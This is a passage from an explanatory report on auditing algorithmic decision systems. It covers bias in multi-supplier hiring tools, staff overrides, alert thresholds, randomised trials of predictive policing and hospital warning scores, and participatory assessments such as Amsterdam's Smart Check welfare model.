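Galdón-Clavell also argues that the system would have passed an audit of the kind New York requires, which is doubtful. Those audits measure whom a tool selects, not whom an employer hires, and the overall shortlisting rates already showed a gap between women and men. In 2017, about 18% of candidates were shortlisted, and the rate for women was about 6.5 percentage points below the rate for men, which implies a ratio of roughly 0.7. By 2022, the gap had shrunk to 1.3 points and the ratio was close to 0.87. The finding of equality in hiring is also weak, because the agency does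 not systematically collect employers' decisions.

The audit could not separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts, so it is more useful for deciding where to investigate than for identifying who discriminated. Galdón-Clavell rules out candidates' preferences as the reason for the full-time gap because analysts do the matching. But one of the paper's charts refers to the "role applied to", which suggests that candidates may have had some choice. Without data on experience, the gap could also have several other causes, innocent or unfair.

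Its results for non-binary candidates are even less certain. These candidates reached a shortlist in 10 of 285 entries, or 3.5%, compared with 11.9% for men. None was forwarded to an employer, but the forwarding rate for Spanish candidates was only about 0.5%, so one or two at most would have been expected.

### Tools built from several suppliers' parts

A hiring system may combine one company's CV parser, which turns a document into data, with another company's ranking model and the employer's own cut-off. Suppose the parser ignores part-time jobs, and that among 100 women and 100 men with five years' experience, 30 women and five men gained some of it part-time. An employer that requires five years will pass 70 women and 95 men, a ratio of 0.74. The parser will cause no such gap at an employer without that requirement. The ranking model applies the requirement correctly to the data it receives,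 and the parser's supplier may not know about the requirement.

*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research and three sets of rules on such systems. Suppliers design the algorithms but rarely see how employers configure them, and employers usually can't inspect the algorithms. New York's law places its duties on the employer, and a supplier can cite trade secrets to decline to take part in an audit. Each company may believe it has complied even though the combined system discriminates.

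Sharma and Molamohammadi conclude that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if all of them cooperated. That seems too pessimistic, because an employer whose suppliers cooperated could submit test CVs at the start and save each component's output, which would reveal the missing part-time jobs in the example. The harder problem is getting that cooperation written into contracts. The paper contains no new measurements, so it does not show how often such faults occur.

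Few audits examine how the parts of an AI system work together or with their surroundings. For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits of this kind. About two-thirds proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. Of the 58, 69% considered technical performance, but only 10% considered whether components were compatible and 7% whether somebody had clear authority over decisions. One audit was presented as an assessment of systems for classifying melanoma but measured only the model's performance. Aviation certification, by contrast, requires testing the whole system for faults that arise at that level. Davis and colleagues searched in November 2024, so their count leaves out more recent audits.

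### When staff override a score

Staff can often reject a score. Davis and colleagues describe a child-welfare tool whose users can accept or override its risk scores. This discretion can correct bias in a score or introduce new unfairness. Doctors corrected little of the bias in the hospital score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

In an invented example of the opposite risk, a court's risk tool gives 100 Black and 100 White defendants identical scores and recommends releasing them all. Judges override the recommendation and detain 30 Black and 15 White defendants. The release rates are then 70% and 85%, a ratio of 0.82, although both groups had the same scores.

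To detect bias in overrides, an auditor can compare override rates between groups of people with the same score. A difference is a reason to investigate but does not establish bias, because a judge may know something that the score leaves out. The auditor can partly check decisions to release people despite high risk scores by seeing whether they reoffend. Decisions to detain are much harder to check because no one can observe what a detained person would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels. Reasons recorded at the time would help, but many institutions do not keep them. Barcelona's analysts, for instance, did not record why they excluded a candidate.

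### Alerts that staff have no time to answer

*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines how the best alert threshold depends on staff time. Its main example, restated here for a hospital, has 100 patients whose chances of needing treatment are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and a score that ranks them perfectly by that chance. Staff respond to 60% of the patients the system flags and 10% of the others. If they can't treat everyone they respond to, who gets treated is random.

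The last two columns show how many patients who need treatment would receive it, on average, under these assumptions.

| Patients flagged | Patients staff respond to | Time to treat 40 | Time to treat 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | 18 | 7.1 |
| 40 | 30 | 21 | 7.0 |
| 60 | 40 | 26 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 60 | 20 | 5.0 |

If a hospital has time to treat 40 patients and flags only 40, ten places go unused. If it has time for only ten, extra alerts let less ill patients take places from sicker ones. The best threshold is therefore lower in the first case than in the second, although the score is the same. When time is short, however, reducing the number of flags from 40 to 30 gains almost nothing, whereas flagging everyone is a serious mistake.

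Chan and colleagues also ran simulations using data from a sepsis warning system in eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. Commonly used thresholds gave up to 40% less benefit than the best one. A model with an AUROC of 0.806 outperformed one with an AUROC of 0.826 by up to 22.8% when each used its best threshold. This can happen because AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, while a hospital with limited staff will use only some of them.

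These are the largest differences in a simulation, so a typical hospital should expect smaller ones. The basic model also assumes that staff respond to the same share of alerts however many they receive. Nurses who get many false alarms may start to ignore alerts, which would make excessive alerts more harmful than the model predicts.

### How a randomised trial works

Even complete records of a process do not show what would have happened without the tool. Many studies compare results before and after an institution introduces it. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, warn that other events at the same time can distort such comparisons. If a hospital hires more nurses in the same month it introduces an alert, it can't tell whether the alert or the extra staff reduced deaths.

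In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets the tool. On average, the groups then differ only in the tool and its consequences, so a difference in results beyond what chance would produce is evidence of the tool's effect. Researchers usually compare the groups as originally assigned, even if some staff ignored the tool, so they measure the effect of introducing it under real conditions.

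Trials often randomise whole wards or police districts, because a nurse who learns from alerts about one patient may treat the next patient differently. This has a cost in precision. The number of patients a trial needs rises by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between wards. For example, if 60,000 patients are spread over 74 wards and ρ is 0.01, the factor is about nine. The trial is then only as precise as one that randomised about 6,600 patients individually.

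A stepped-wedge trial introduces the tool to every ward, but at different times chosen at random. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes such a trial in 45 wards. No ward receives alerts for the first two months, then five more wards start receiving them every two months until all 45 do. Because every ward eventually gets the tool, it is easier for a hospital to agree to the trial. But more wards receive alerts in later months, so the researchers must separate the effect of the alerts from other changes over time, which in this trial included the COVID-19 pandemic.

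### Trials of predictive policing

The main trials of crime forecasts are old, and they measured different things.

In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested crime-forecasting software in three Los Angeles police divisions over 510 days between 2011 and 2013. Each day, the software and a crime analyst separately chose 20 small boxes on the map for each 12-hour shift. Officers were randomly given one of the two maps and did not know that there were two sources. In separate accuracy tests in Los Angeles and Kent, England, 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime occurred in the software's boxes as in the analysts'.

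With the software's maps, patrols were associated with an average fall in crime of 7.4%. With the analysts' maps, the effect was less than half as large and not statistically significant. The 7.4% comes from the relationship between crime and the time officers spent in the boxes, not from a simple comparison of software days with analyst days, and nobody randomised that time. Officers went to the boxes when they were free, so they may have spent less time there on days with more crime, which would make patrols look more effective than they were. According to *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a review by the R Street Institute, a think tank, several of the researchers also had a financial stake in PredPol, which sold the software.

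The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* describes a 2012 trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that compared policing guided by forecasts with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places where crime has been concentrated. The R Street Institute reports that the forecasts produced no meaningful fall in property crime.

For *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. In one group, officers were told about the forecast areas at the start of their shift. Two other groups also sent a dedicated car, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. The fourth group had no forecasts. The researchers tested the effect on property crime for three months in 2015 and on violent crime for three months the following winter.

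Districts with marked cars had 31% fewer property crimes in the forecast areas than districts without forecasts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.208), and the plausible range ran from about 73% fewer crimes to 78% more. The other two approaches had no clear benefit, and the areas had too little violent crime to draw conclusions. The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) reports Ratcliffe's own estimate that the 31% amounted to three crimes in three months. The trial paper's description of "substantial benefits" is therefore too strong.

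The Philadelphia trial also could not show what the software contributed, because no district sent a dedicated car to places chosen without it. An extra marked car might have reduced crime just as much in the places with the most crime the previous year. The Los Angeles trial was better designed to measure the software's contribution, because both maps marked the same number of boxes for patrol.

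### Trials of hospital warnings

The largest recent trial of a machine-learning warning score has more encouraging results. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports on 60,893 hospital stays in 74 units across two American health systems. Half of the units, chosen at random, showed staff the score. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025 (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*).

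CONCERN estimates a patient's risk from how often nurses check on the patient and what they record. It deliberately relies on staff suspicion because it is meant to make nurses' concern visible to doctors.

After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower in units that displayed the score, with a plausible range of 22% to 47%. Stays were about a tenth shorter. Unexpected transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more likely, perhaps because staff acted sooner.

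There were 181 deaths in 33,024 stays with the score and 265 in 27,869 without it. These raw figures exaggerate the benefit because the group without the score included 12 intensive care units and the other group had nine, a difference the adjusted result accounts for. More seriously, the analysis counted a death only when it was the patient's first adverse event, so it excluded patients who were transferred unexpectedly to intensive care and later died there. Since units with the score had more transfers, this rule may have lowered their death count and may explain part of the apparent benefit.

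A much simpler alert, a standard rule based on three bedside signs (breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state), also reduced deaths. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues tested it in five Saudi hospitals in the stepped-wedge trial described above (*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, 2024). *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that, among 60,055 patients, deaths in hospital within 90 days were significantly less common with screening. A hospital considering a complex model should therefore compare it with a simple rule as well as with no alert.

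Smaller trials have measured how quickly patients receive treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes a Thai trial with 256 sepsis patients in the alert group and 318 in the comparison group. The alert raised the share who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. In another trial, with 598 emergency patients, the median wait fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. The hospital also notified a pharmacist automatically, so the improvement may have depended on having another person ready to act.

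### Why trials are rare, and what they leave out

Most research evaluates predictions without measuring the effects of using them. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing (2024)* found strong evidence in only six of 161 studies. In *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three of 11 studies measured the effects of using the alerts, and only one of those was randomised.

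Size is one obstacle to field trials. A trial needs about 35,000 patients in each group, and more if it randomises whole wards, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 1.0% to 0.8%. The institution must also withhold the tool from some people or places, which becomes difficult once staff believe it works. Mohler and colleagues write that researchers can't ethically remove policing from an area to create a comparison, so they have to compare one kind of policing with another. The supplier may also replace the software before the results appear.

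A trial large enough to measure an average effect may be far too small to measure the effect on a minority. The CONCERN analysis counted 446 deaths. A group that accounted for 5% of them would have about 22, too few to distinguish a one-third reduction from chance. The tool could fail or harm that group while the overall result remained good. A trial can also miss harm because of the outcome it measures. The Philadelphia trial measured crime, so its results do not show whether officers stopped more innocent people in the forecast areas.

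When a trial finds no benefit, the result alone does not explain why. In policing, the forecasts may have been wrong, officers may not have gone to the right places, or their presence may not have deterred anyone. The researchers in Philadelphia joined officers on 101 patrols to find out more. During the property-crime phase, at least half of the observed cars were in the forecast areas for only about three and a half hours of the eight-hour shift. A hospital can also record whether each alert reached a nurse, whether the nurse examined the patient, and whether treatment changed. Without such records, it may replace an accurate model when the problem is that nobody was free to respond.

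## Participatory assessment: evidence from the people affected

A field trial measures only the outcomes its designers chose. Participatory assessment adds evidence and objections from people who are affected by a system or use it daily. They may know about a harm that nobody has measured, or object to a purpose that the designers took for granted.

### What participants control

The word "participation" covers arrangements that give people very different amounts of power.

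| What participants control | Example | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of problems | A job applicant complains that an online test does not work with a screen reader | The system's owner |
| The search for faults | Volunteers try out an image generator and record stereotypes | The owner, perhaps under public pressure |
| The criteria | Welfare recipients choose which groups and errors a bias test must cover | The owner, once an auditor has applied the criteria |
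| Whether the system is used | A patient panel can veto a hospital's purchase of a risk score | The participants |

Even a simple report can have an effect if it becomes public. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) describes how Twitter users noticed bias in the software that cropped their pictures. Twitter then released the code and offered cash prizes for demonstrating further harms.

The people affected by a system rarely control whether it is used. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, cite a survey of more than 80 papers in which most projects did no more than consult people.

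### Users who search for faults

*Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) examined 15 cases in which users detected or investigated harmful algorithmic behaviour while using a platform normally. The researchers started from prominent cases, so their work shows that users can find such problems, but not how often they do.

*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) reports that DeVos and colleagues ran a series of behavioural studies in 2022 to learn why users often find harms that expert audits miss. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports that users' own experience of bias strongly influenced where they looked. Someone whose surname often causes trouble may therefore test names that an expert would not think of, but a group with no disabled members may never test for bias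 against disabled people.

The number of participants also matters. If a share p of people would notice a fault, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen participants notices it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A panel of 15 has a 79% chance of finding a fault that one person in ten would notice, but a 26% chance if one in fifty would. Enlarging the panel to 45 raises the 26% to 60%. Recruiting people with relevant experience raises p and may be cheaper than enlarging the group.

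Participants also do better with some structure. *MonitrLLM* (2026) summarises a 2022 study by Lam and colleagues in which people without technical training led audits of a whole system when they had help forming hypotheses, collecting evidence and communicating results. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), community members with no auditing experience used guided questions and a list of harm types to identify harms to queer people. They worked on hypothetical scenarios, so the results are evidence about the method, not about any system in use.

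*WeAudit* (2025) tested real image generators. Over three weeks, 45 users each spent 40 minutes on an individual audit. Other users then checked the reports, and 10 people who work on generative AI in industry reviewed them. The industry review tests whether professionals find users' reports useful, but learning what users find that professionals miss would require both groups to audit the same model separately.

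Some evidence suggests that lay people and experts notice different things. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Haque and colleagues in which community members, technical experts and police discussed a crime-mapping application. The community members were more likely than the experts to question the reason for having it. In the search-engine workshops reported in *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), participants asked who benefits from a ranking and whom it excludes. But they also overlooked problems, apparently because users learn to look for only certain kinds of error. Lay audits are therefore a useful addition to expert audits but a poor replacement for them.

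### Amsterdam's welfare model, from consultation to decision

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. It used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and learned from 3,400 past investigations. The city's consultation is unusually well documented, by the local research platform openresearch.amsterdam and in an investigation by three news organisations, Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It went through these steps:

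1. **Recruitment.** The city used an existing advisory body, the Participation Council, which had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and their advocates.
2. **Presentation.** In late 2021, the developers explained the model's purpose, data, variables and bias analysis, and how it would change the work of city staff.
3. **Questions.** Members questioned the developers at this meeting and discussed the plan at two more.
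4. **Formal advice.** In March 2022, the Participation Council advised the city to stop.
5. **Response.** The developers removed some variables, including age, but continued the project.
6. **Decision.** After a pilot in 2023, the alderman responsible for social affairs ended the project that November. The elected city council agreed the following April.

#### What the Participation Council objected to

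The members considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. They also objected to the use of personal data without democratic control, and called the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

A bias test could have measured the effect of age, but no test could settle how much intrusion is acceptable. Statistics can still show how many people a model would wrongly flag. Among 1,000 applications, 30 would be fraudulent. With invented error rates, a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.20, a model would flag 21 of those 30 and 194 others, so about nine in ten flags would fall on people who had not committed fraud. The city was also looking for other serious errors in applications, so its flags were probably wrong less often than in this example.

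#### What changed

The city's first test, in May 2022, found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one. The developers gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, which removed the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, where it showed a different bias, against women and Dutch nationals. The journalists also found the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city's bias analysis had not covered.

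The accounts conflict on how well the model worked. According to the Pulitzer Center article, it flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The page on openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Both report that the city could not rule out discrimination.

The page also credits citizens' concerns with ultimately ending the project, but the dates support a weaker claim. The city continued for 20 months after the Participation Council told it to stop, and gave up only after its own pilot. The clearest effect of the consultation was the removal of variables.

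Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the members would ever have accepted the model, because there was "too much emotion" among them about the benefits system. He may be right, but they also gave reasons, and consulting members has little value if they can't reasonably refuse.

A stronger reply to the critics is that the bias continued after the project ended. The city went back to caseworkers, who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, responded that the members had always called the old process discriminatory. The city had asked them about a model, but their complaint was about how the city treated welfare recipients.

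### A workshop on AI in British policing

Jorgensen and colleagues held a one-day workshop for 15 people from the police, 11 community representatives and four academics. Mixed groups discussed 13 uses of AI, with a focus on racial bias. They rated each use as low risk, medium risk or unacceptable, and wrote down their reasons and the checks they would require. The organisers changed the groups at midday so that nobody worked with the same people twice.

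Scores that predict whether a person will reoffend met the strongest opposition. Four of the six groups rated them unacceptable and the other two gave no rating. Participants objected to the purpose of the scores. They suggested asking what would help a person not to reoffend, such as housing or a job, which neither side in the COMPAS dispute was measuring.

Participants also questioned the data behind other systems. One commented that people see Black women as less vulnerable, which would bias the training data for tools that predict who will become a victim of crime. An auditor who checked such a tool only against the same records could miss this bias. When discussing software that searches body-camera footage for misconduct, participants pointed out that officers can switch the cameras off.

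The groups that rated live face recognition called it medium risk. Their conditions included using it only for serious crime, being open about who is on the watchlist, and checking the watchlist for bias, which benchmarks of the software's error rates cannot detect.

The paper's abstract describes three uses as rejected outright, which is too strong. Only the reoffending scores were unacceptable to every group that gave a rating. Two out of five groups found predicting victims unacceptable, and three out of five objected to software that advises whether to continue an investigation.

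The workshop was not binding on anyone. Jorgensen and colleagues warn against misusing their work by citing it as support for buying a technology or as proof that a police force has consulted communities.

### Scoring police face recognition against criteria

Radiya-Dixit (2022), in *A Sociotechnical Audit*, assessed three British police trials of face recognition using 41 yes-or-no questions on the law, technical reliability, human decisions and oversight. A conference version with Gina Neff followed in 2023. Each "yes" scores one point, while a "no" or a question that public information can't answer scores zero. The totals below add up the published scores.

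| Trial | Total | Consulting civil society and experts | Community engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Wales Police, live cameras, 2017–2019 | 3 of 41 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Metropolitan Police, live cameras, 2016–2019 | 1 of 41 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| South Wales Police, phone app, 2021–2022 | 7 of 41 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The audit covers harms that accuracy tests leave out. South Wales Police used live cameras at a peaceful protest without assessing whether they might deter people from protesting. None of the trials offered a clear way for people harmed by the technology to seek redress, and the police's documents were not fully accessible to disabled people or available in immigrant languages. Radiya-Dixit notes that bias tests that sort everyone into men and women can miss errors affecting transgender and non-binary people.

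The scoring is severe because it gives no partial credit. A force that made its documents accessible but did not translate them would score zero on that question. Every question also counts equally, whether it concerns a whistleblower policy or the system's accuracy. The totals are good evidence that the police published and consulted very little, but they do not measure how much harm the trials caused.

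Affected people had only a small part in the audit itself. Radiya-Dixit drafted the questions from government guidance and existing research, then revised them after informal conversations with 35 people from police organisations, government, universities and civil society. The result is best described as an expert audit that checks whether the police consulted the public. The audit did not cause the main legal setback to these trials, because the Court of Appeal had already ruled the first South Wales trial unlawful in 2020.

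### Families and caseworkers on child-welfare scores

Some American child-welfare agencies use risk scores to help decide which families to investigate. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022) reports on seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents who had been through the system. Each workshop consisted of a ten-minute explanation of the scores, an hour's discussion and then a 20-minute design exercise. The researchers left each group's notes in place for later groups to comment on. This helped participants develop one another's ideas, but it makes agreement between the groups weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

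Participants feared that the scores would repeat or worsen existing problems in child welfare. They suggested using data to support families and proposed alternatives that needed no prediction. An auditor comparing error rates between Black and White families would not have considered these options.

Researchers ran the workshops, so no agency was obliged to respond. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a well-known score of this kind. Pandey and Saxena argue that procurement and design decisions there had limited what the community could influence before any engagement began.

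### Turning a complaint into a test

An auditor can often test what participants report. Suppose a patient panel tells a hospital that nurses write less about patients who speak little English. A warning score that relies on nurses' records, as CONCERN does, might underestimate those patients' risk. The hospital could compare the score's sensitivity across patients' first languages, a check it might not have considered without the panel.

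The complaints alone cannot show how common a harm is. The number an institution receives is roughly

people harmed × share who know what happened × share of those who complain

The number of complaints is an unreliable measure of how many people hiring software wrongly rejects, because rejected applicants rarely know that an algorithm was involved. Even in New York, where employers must tell applicants, few notices were easy to find. If software wrongly rejects 500 people, 10% of them learn that it was involved and 20% of those complain, the employer will receive 10 complaints. It would also receive 10 if the software wrongly rejected only 50 people, all of them knew and 20% complained. Complaint counts are just as unreliable for comparing groups, because some groups are more likely to complain than others.

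A survey can reach people who did not complain. But the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), which deals with social media, warns that people's memories are unreliable and that surveys rarely establish what caused a problem. It also describes crowd-sourced audits, in which volunteers record what a platform shows them, for example with a browser extension. These audits don't rely on memory, but they suit hiring and lending less well because an applicant may see only the final decision.

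People affected can also explain why an appeal process fails. A Dutch welfare recipient called Ceylan, whose statement appears in a doctoral thesis by Kersing (2026), demands to see every file, note and notification that the municipality holds. Without those records, a recipient would struggle to dispute a score. In a study of benefit recipients described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

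### What impact assessments require

An algorithmic impact assessment is a written study of how a system could affect people. Radiya-Dixit explains that the organisation planning to use the system usually carries out the assessment before deployment, for internal use, whereas outsiders usually audit a system after deployment. A typical assessment describes the system's purpose and data, identifies who might be harmed, and sets out safeguards and remaining risks. Some assessments focus on data protection, others on equality or human rights.

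The duty to consult is often weak. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that must assess a risky use of personal data has to seek the views of the people concerned, or their representatives, "where appropriate". This leaves the organisation room to decide that consultation is not appropriate, and it does not have to follow the views it receives. None of the three trials met the higher standard in Radiya-Dixit's audit, which required police to consult the public directly, especially marginalised communities, and to justify any decision to disregard their views.

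Amsterdam carried out data protection, AI and human rights assessments for Smart Check, according to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. These assessments did not prevent bias in the pilot. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It does not mention the Participation Council's advice, so readers would not learn from it that welfare recipients' representatives had opposed the model.

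### Who takes part, and who pays

The choice of participants can determine the result. Jorgensen and colleagues recruited mainly through a police programme on race, so their community representatives were people willing to work with the police. They acknowledge that people who reject such cooperation were absent, and one participant noted that young people were missing too. Workshop participants were also more accepting of AI than 40 Police Scotland practitioners in an earlier interview study, which is a reason not to assume that either group represents "the police" or "the community".

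Including affected people in a workshop does not guarantee them an equal say. Some community representatives at the workshop needed encouragement to speak because they felt they lacked technical expertise. Many of the police knew no more about AI than these representatives did, but seemed to need less encouragement.

Participation takes time, and unpaid sessions favour people who can spare it. Pandey and Saxena cite research on the personal time, money and emotional effort that participatory work demands. Payment would help, but participants who depend on the system's owner for their fee may be reluctant to criticise the system. An independent funder can avoid this problem, and a research grant covered the costs of the policing workshop. Welfare recipients may also have to declare the fee as income. Prizes for finding faults, like Twitter's, go only to people who report harms that the judges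 recognise.

### Consultation without power

Pandey and Saxena analysed 22 documents on three American public systems and concluded that agencies fall into a "legibility trap", in which they record input they can easily count and process, such as attendance and coded comments, but filter out demands not to use a system at all. The agencies can then truthfully claim to have consulted people.

In Detroit, a fully documented process on police surveillance produced no change, and the campaigner Tawana Petty described being "beyond exhausted" after years of organising. Oakland, California, did better because a local law gives the community a formal role in decisions about police surveillance technology. But the law has an exception for urgent circumstances, and its supporters immediately saw that it could be used to get around the law.

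The theory fits Amsterdam's register entry, but the city's researchers recorded and published the Participation Council's demand to stop. The main problem there was that the city could overrule the members. Pandey and Saxena also treat Oakland's partial success as consistent with the theory, so it is hard to see what evidence would count against it. Legal power seems a simpler explanation for the difference between Oakland and Detroit, although two cities are too few to establish this.

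*Who Audits the Auditors?* combines 10 interviews with a survey of 152 people in the field, 56 of whom had worked on an audit. Of the 46 auditors who answered a question about involving the people most at risk of harm, 19 (41%) called it critical. Only two auditors supplied documents showing that they had involved these people. Others may still have done so, because only seven auditors shared any documentation of their methods, and several cited client confidentiality. The survey also did not systematically include community-based auditors, so it may understate how often affected people take part.

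The interviewees were often pessimistic. An internal auditor at a social media company had seen many workshops with sticky notes lead to "a couple of product tweaks", but never to a change in the model, code or data. An auditor at another technology company said the company would never consult affected communities if doing so might cost it a lucrative contract. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, argued that a town hall meeting is not enough and that auditors need to spend time with people where they live.

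System owners often ignore expert auditors too. In the survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the owner did not make, and 65% lacked a commitment from the owner to fix problems by a set date. Affected people would be wise to ask for that commitment before they take part, and for a promise of written reasons for any advice the owner rejects.
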